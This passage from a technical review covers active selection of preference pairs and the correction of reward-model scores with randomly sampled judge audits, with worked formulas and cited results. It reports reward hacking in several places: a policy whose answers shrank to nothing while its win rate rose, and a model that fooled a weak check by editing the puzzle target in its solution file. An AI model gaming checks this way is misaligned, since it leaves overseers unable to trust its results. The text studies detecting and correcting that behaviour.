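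Selection was also slow. A cycle of choosing data and updating the policy took 181 seconds instead of 9, or 20.2 times as long. For a developer with an expensive judge, this extra time would still cost much less than the labels. If a cycle labels 64 pairs at 5.6 cents each, the labels cost $3.58, while the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents on a GPU rented at $4 an hour. Selection saved no labels here, but saving even a tenth of them would have more than covered the extra GPU cost.

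The exception is Gemma-2B on harmlessness, where some runs with random selection collapsed and lost much of their general ability, while the runs with active selection stayed stable. Win rates don't reveal this kind of failure. As one Gemma policy trained against Beaver, the average length of its answers fell from 206 characters to zero while its win rate rose above 70%.

Oh and colleagues conclude that selection may make fragile training more stable, but their full results only modestly support this. Across 27 comparisons, average accuracy fell by more than nine points six times with random selection and three times with active selection. In one comparison, only active selection collapsed. Neither method had such a fall with a GPT-5 judge. A developer worried about collapse would therefore do better to use a stronger judge than to add a selection rule.

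### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is the selection rule. Oh and colleagues' rule uses the policy's own probabilities, not a reward model's uncertainty, and both of its steps have a weakness. The entropy estimate adds up the surprise of every token without dividing by length, so it favors prompts with long answers. The second step looks for large gaps, as DeltaUCB does, but the gaps are in what the policy has already learned. DPO weights each pair by

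$$\sigma(-m)$$

where *m* is the implicit margin in favor of the answer the judge prefers. A pair with no margin has a weight of 0.5. If the margin is 3 and the judge agrees with the policy, the weight is only 0.05. The rule therefore spends many labels on pairs that barely change the policy. The policies in *ActiveUltraFeedback* had not yet trained on any of the pairs, so every margin started at zero and even obvious pairs had full weight. The practical lesson is to measure gaps with a separate reward model. Nobody has yet run both rules in the same setup, though, so the size of this effect is unknown.

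The variety of the candidates probably matters at least as much. If quality follows a bell curve, two random answers differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of 30 differ by 4.1. Answers from 30 different models also vary more than repeated samples from one policy. Oh and colleagues' rule compared two answers per prompt from a single policy, which left almost no choice within a prompt. Groups in reinforcement learning fall in between. The best and worst of 16 answers differ by 3.5 standard deviations on average, and selecting among them takes little extra compute because the policy has to write them anyway.

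It also matters what the labels train. A policy trained with DPO benefits from clear contrasts, but a reward model may learn more from pairs whose order it doesn't yet know. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, choose the pair with the largest value of

$$D - |\hat m|$$

where *m̂* is the reward model's estimated margin and *D* is the uncertainty around it. A pair with a margin of 3 and an uncertainty of 2 scores −1, because even its lowest plausible margin favors the same answer. A pair with a margin of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.6 scores 0.4, so it gets the label. A near-tie that the model already understands well, with a margin of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.15, scores only 0.05. This last case may explain why Gleave and Irving gained nothing by choosing pairs near 50%, since that rule ignores *D*.

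In theory, choosing which samples to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose 100 unrelated comparisons each need their own estimate, and one has a margin of 0.1 while the others have margins of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing uncertainty equally everywhere takes about 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels, while Zhao and Jun's rule takes about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200. This assumes that labelling the same pair again gives an independent label, which would not hold for a judge that repeats its verdict.

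Zhao and Jun tested the rule on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, training only a linear output layer on a frozen model. Over 50 runs, the rule consistently produced more accurate reward models than random choice and four other rules. Its reward models also did better at picking the best of eight answers, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy. DeltaUCB's large-gap pairs produced the best reward model in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which seems to conflict with these results, but DeltaUCB picks two answers for every prompt, while their rule picks which ready-made pairs to label.

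Together, these results suggest that the judge's labels are more useful on pairs that the reward model is unsure about. Large-gap pairs are useful for training the policy, but the reward model is most likely to rank them correctly, so a judge adds little there beyond an occasional audit of the highest scores. Asghari and colleagues similarly use a model of reward uncertainty to guide which of the policy's answers get a label, and credit part of their tenfold saving to it. Their simpler online version labels two randomly chosen answers out of 16, then also trains the policy on the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest, without requesting labels for those.

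Unreliable labels can cancel the benefit of active selection. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), none of the methods did better with active than with random selection when crowd workers labelled the control tasks, possibly because the workers had conflicting preferences. A developer can check for unreliable labels by having the judge compare a few hundred actively selected pairs twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. If the judge changes its preferred answer much more often than it does on random pairs, the selection rule is spending the labelling budget on pairs that the judge can't rank reliably.

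## Can a few judge labels correct the cheap scores instead of replacing them?

A few randomly sampled judge labels can remove the reward model's errors on average. Unlike relabelling, this correction leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects what the policy learns from its scores. But it makes each update much noisier, and no published training run appears to have tested it with a judge as the trusted scorer.

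### Correcting an average

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 answers between 0 and 1, and the average is 0.70. The judge then scores 100 of them, chosen at random. On those 100, the reward model's average is 0.71 and the judge's is 0.58, so the reward model scores 0.13 too high. Subtracting this from 0.70 gives 0.57, an estimate of the average the judge would have given all 1,000.

The judge's 0.58 is already an estimate of that average, but the corrected figure is usually more precise because it adjusts for which answers happened to be picked for the audit. Here, the reward model's scores suggest that the 100 audited answers were slightly better than the rest.

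Statisticians call the cheap score a *control variate*, meaning a quantity that varies with the one they want to estimate and is cheap enough to average over many cases. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that survey statisticians have long used such corrections. *Prediction-powered inference*, developed in 2023, applies the idea to predictions from machine-learning models.

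Subtracting 0.13 from every score would not change training, because a constant cancels out of the advantages. A growing average gap is still a useful warning, since it suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the reward model. The correction has to differ between answers to change what the policy learns.

### Correcting individual scores

For each answer, let *f* be the reward model's score, *Y* the judge's score and π the probability of an audit. Let ξ be 1 if the system audits the answer and 0 if it does not. The corrected score is

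$$f + \frac{\xi}{\pi}\,(Y - f)$$

An unaudited answer keeps its reward model score, *f*. For an audited answer, the system adds the judge's correction, *Y* − *f*, multiplied by 1/π to make up for the times it would not have audited that answer. Since ξ is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise, ξ/π averages 1, and the corrected score averages *f* + (*Y* − *f*) = *Y*. It is therefore an *unbiased* estimate of the judge's score, however bad the reward model is.

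Suppose the reward model gives a bad answer 0.9, the judge would give it 0, and the audit probability is 10%. The answer gets 0.9 + 10 × (0 − 0.9) = −8.1 if it is audited and 0.9 if it isn't. The average is 0.1 × (−8.1) + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, which is the judge's score.

The next table puts this answer in a group with three others, on which the reward model and the judge agree.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
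|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Judge's score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Advantage, answer 1 not audited (90% of the time) | 0.53 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.40 |
| Advantage, answer 1 audited (10% of the time) | −8.47 | 3.00 | 2.87 | 2.60 |
| Average advantage | −0.37 | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.10 |

The last row matches the advantages that the judge's scores would give, but no single update resembles it. Nine out of ten updates encourage the bad answer. The tenth discourages it 23 times as strongly as the judge's scores would, and also strongly encourages answer 4, which the judge scores below average.

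The correction also doesn't improve accuracy on answers the judge has not seen. The recovery fraction used for cascades therefore can't measure the correction's benefit, which appears only over many updates.

### Reducing the noise

The variance of a corrected score is

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,(Y-f)^2$$

For the bad answer, the variance is 9 × 0.81 = 7.29, which is a standard deviation of 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Auditing 20% of answers instead of 10% lowers the standard deviation only to 1.8. The variance is zero if the reward model and the judge give the answer the same score.

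A developer can reduce the noise by trusting the cheap scores less. With a weight λ, the corrected score becomes

$$\lambda f + \frac{\xi}{\pi}\,(Y - \lambda f)$$

which still averages *Y* for any fixed λ. A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the reward model. With λ = 0.5, the bad answer gets 0.45 or −4.05 instead of 0.9 or −8.1. But an answer that both scorers rate 0.5 now gets 0.25 or 2.75, where before it always got 0.5. A lower weight therefore reduces the noise from wrong scores and adds noise to right ones. The best weight is roughly the slope of the line that best predicts the judge's scores from the cheap ones, so it is close to 0 for a useless reward model.

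For an average, such as the one over 1,000 answers, the best weight cuts the variance to about 1 − ρ² times the variance from the judge's labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the two scorers. This assumes the judge scores only a small share of the answers. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 judge labels combined with the reward model's scores are as informative as 526 judge labels alone. At 0.5, they are as informative as only 133.

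The system has to estimate the weight λ and should do so from earlier batches, as Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient Prediction with Control Variates in the Cheap-Forward Regime*. A weight computed from the current batch depends on the same errors it multiplies, which can reintroduce bias.

Different kinds of sample may need different weights. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses human labels to correct a judge's comparisons of language models, with a separate weight for each pair of models. In simulations, the average weight approached 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one. A hybrid reward could similarly use separate weights for mathematics and safety, since a reward model may agree with the judge much more closely on one than on the other.

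### Why a cascade needs random audits

The unweighted formula also describes a cascade, where a hard threshold sets π to 1 for uncertain samples and 0 for confident ones. Uncertain samples get the judge's score, and confident ones keep the reward model's score. The judge never scores samples where the reward model is confident but wrong, so neither weighting nor more judge calls on uncertain samples can correct those errors.

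Auditing a small random share of the confident samples with the judge restores the chance to catch errors among them. In a training run with 51,200 verdicts, a cascade that keeps the reward model's verdict on 75% of samples would keep 38,400, and auditing 2% of those would take 768 judge calls. If the error rate among the kept verdicts rose from 2% to 5%, the audits would find about 38 errors instead of about 15. They would also provide the judge-labeled confident samples that a developer needs to recalibrate the threshold.

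Correcting the rewards with such rare audits can produce extreme values. At a 2% audit rate, the bad answer from the example would get a corrected reward of −44.1. Rare audits are probably better used for monitoring and for retraining the reward model, with the weighted correction applied only where the audit rate is much higher.

The audited answers must also come from the current policy. Judge labels from earlier in training would need the reweighting that Ackermann and colleagues used, and a few labels could then dominate the correction.

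### Setting the audit rate for each sample

The audit rate can vary between samples. A sample audited at rate π adds (*Y* − *f*)²/π to the variance, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the rate, so for a fixed number of audits the best rate is proportional to the typical size of the error. Suppose the reward model is typically off by 0.4 on half of the samples and by 0.1 on the other half, and we can audit 10% of all samples. The best rates are then 16% and 4%, which give 29% less variance than auditing 10% of each half. A hard threshold might use all the audits on the first half, leaving no way to correct errors in the second.

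In practice, the system has to predict the size of the errors from an uncertainty score. The obvious rule, making the audit rate proportional to that score, can work badly if the scores are noisy. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) instead fits a smooth curve from uncertainty to audit rate, choosing the curve that minimizes the estimated variance.

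In a test on chest X-rays, OPAL estimated how the odds of an enlarged heart differ between patients above and below 40. A pretrained model made a prediction for every image, and OPAL could obtain trusted labels for 10–20% of the images. Its estimates were as precise as estimates made without predictions from nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels. They were also more precise than estimates that used equal or proportional audit rates.

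That estimate is a single number from a fixed dataset, whereas a training run requires a new estimate with billions of dimensions at every update. The uncertainty scores available for reward models also predict errors only weakly.

### Evidence from robots and gradient prediction

The direction of an update is also an average over samples, so the same correction applies to it. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simulated robots. A simulator with altered gravity or friction corresponds to the judge, and the standard simulator corresponds to the reward model. Each update used 100 samples from the altered simulator and up to 100 times as many from the standard one.

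The low-compute simulator's results help only if they correlate with the high-compute simulator's, so both simulators used the same starting states and the same random numbers for choosing actions. Correlation is easier to achieve with a hybrid reward, because the reward model and the judge can score the same answer.

On each of two of the three tasks, the team tried four mild to moderate changes in gravity or friction. The corrected updates beat training on the expensive samples alone in all eight cases, with 20 runs per method in each. When gravity or friction was five times normal, the correlation dropped sharply and the benefit disappeared. On the third task, training on the cheap simulator alone did significant harm after mild to moderate changes, while the corrected updates did about as well as the expensive samples alone.

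The method was safe, but when the cheap simulator was very helpful, methods that learned from it directly sometimes gained more. The method could also use a cheap simulator whose rewards had the wrong sign, because a strong negative correlation is as informative as an equally strong positive one, and the weight changes sign to match. Its main weakness was instability under the largest friction change, which Liu and colleagues think may come from noise in the estimated weight.

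Ciosek and colleagues tested the correction on ordinary next-word training of a language model with 124 million parameters. Each update combined exact gradients for 16 examples with low-precision gradients, which take less compute, for 332 others. Over a run of 10,000 steps, training with uncorrected low-precision gradients kept the loss 0.04 to 0.10 above that of training with exact gradients throughout. The corrected version had a lower loss than exact training early on, but its advantage faded after about 3,400 steps as the low-precision gradients became less accurate.

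These approximate gradients initially explained about 98% of the variation in the exact ones, but only two of four tests with other models and data met the team's targets for saving computation. A reward model is likely to explain far less of the variation in a judge's scores.

### Corrected rewards in language-model training

The closest test so far is *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model on puzzles where it had to reach a target using given numbers. The model could fool a weak check by changing the target in the solution file, but a stronger check caught this. The weak check gave 1.2 for a pass and 0.2 for a well-formed failure. The model was already cheating in a quarter of its answers when training began.

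The team set the value of a caught cheat at −0.8. With 28% of accepted answers audited, the weighted correction turns this into 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94. A second version audits whole groups and weights the advantages instead of the scores. A deliberately biased alternative audits the groups with the fewest accepted answers first and gives each caught cheat −0.8 without weighting. Cheating earns the largest advantage in those groups because few other answers pass.

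| Audit rule | Accepted answers audited | Accuracy on new puzzles, compared with the biased rule |
|---|---|---|
| Biased rule | 28% | – |
| Weighted correction of each score | 28% | 6.1–11.8 points lower |
| Weighted correction of group advantages | 28% | 8.0–11.5 points lower |
| Audit everything | 100% | within about 2 points |

The ranges cover three runs per rule. Both weighted corrections nearly eliminated cheating, so they pushed the policy in the right direction. For a given batch, their average update is the same as the update from auditing everything, which reduced accuracy very little. Their accuracy loss therefore comes from noise and from how the audits are distributed. One run recovered most of the lost accuracy by auditing groups more often when they had few accepted answers.

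Dropping the weighting while keeping the audits random was worse. In one run that audited randomly chosen groups with the plain −0.8 penalty, about half of the answers still involved cheating.

GRPO normally divides by the group's standard deviation, which also breaks the correction because one large penalty inflates the standard deviation. In a group with four honest failures and four cheats, of which the audit catches one, the caught cheat gets an advantage of −2.42. The three uncaught cheats get +0.59 each, and the honest failures get only +0.17 each. In single runs, cheating stayed at 19% with the division and fell below 1% without it. A developer can leave out the division, or normalize first and correct the advantages afterwards.

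If noise costs more than bias, it may pay to apply only part of the correction. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derive the best share when cheap labels are plentiful:

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

With *n* trusted labels, an unbiased correction has a squared error of at least *S*/*n*, where *S* is the noise per trusted label that the cheap scores cannot explain. Adding more cheap scores cannot reduce the error below that level, but applying only part of the correction can. If *B* is the size of the cheap scorer's bias in the update and *B*² equals *S*/*n*, applying half of the correction halves that error. If *B*² is nine times *S*/*n*, the best share of the correction to apply is 90%.

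Frankel and colleagues report that this partial correction beat unbiased corrections in training language models, including a reinforcement learning run on mathematics problems where the trusted source was a check of the final answer. Xia and colleagues use a judge as the cheap scorer and correct its preferences with a small set of human labels. A judge would be a less reliable trusted source than either the answer check or the human labels. If it wrongly rejected a good answer, a 10% audit rate would magnify that mistake tenfold in the update.
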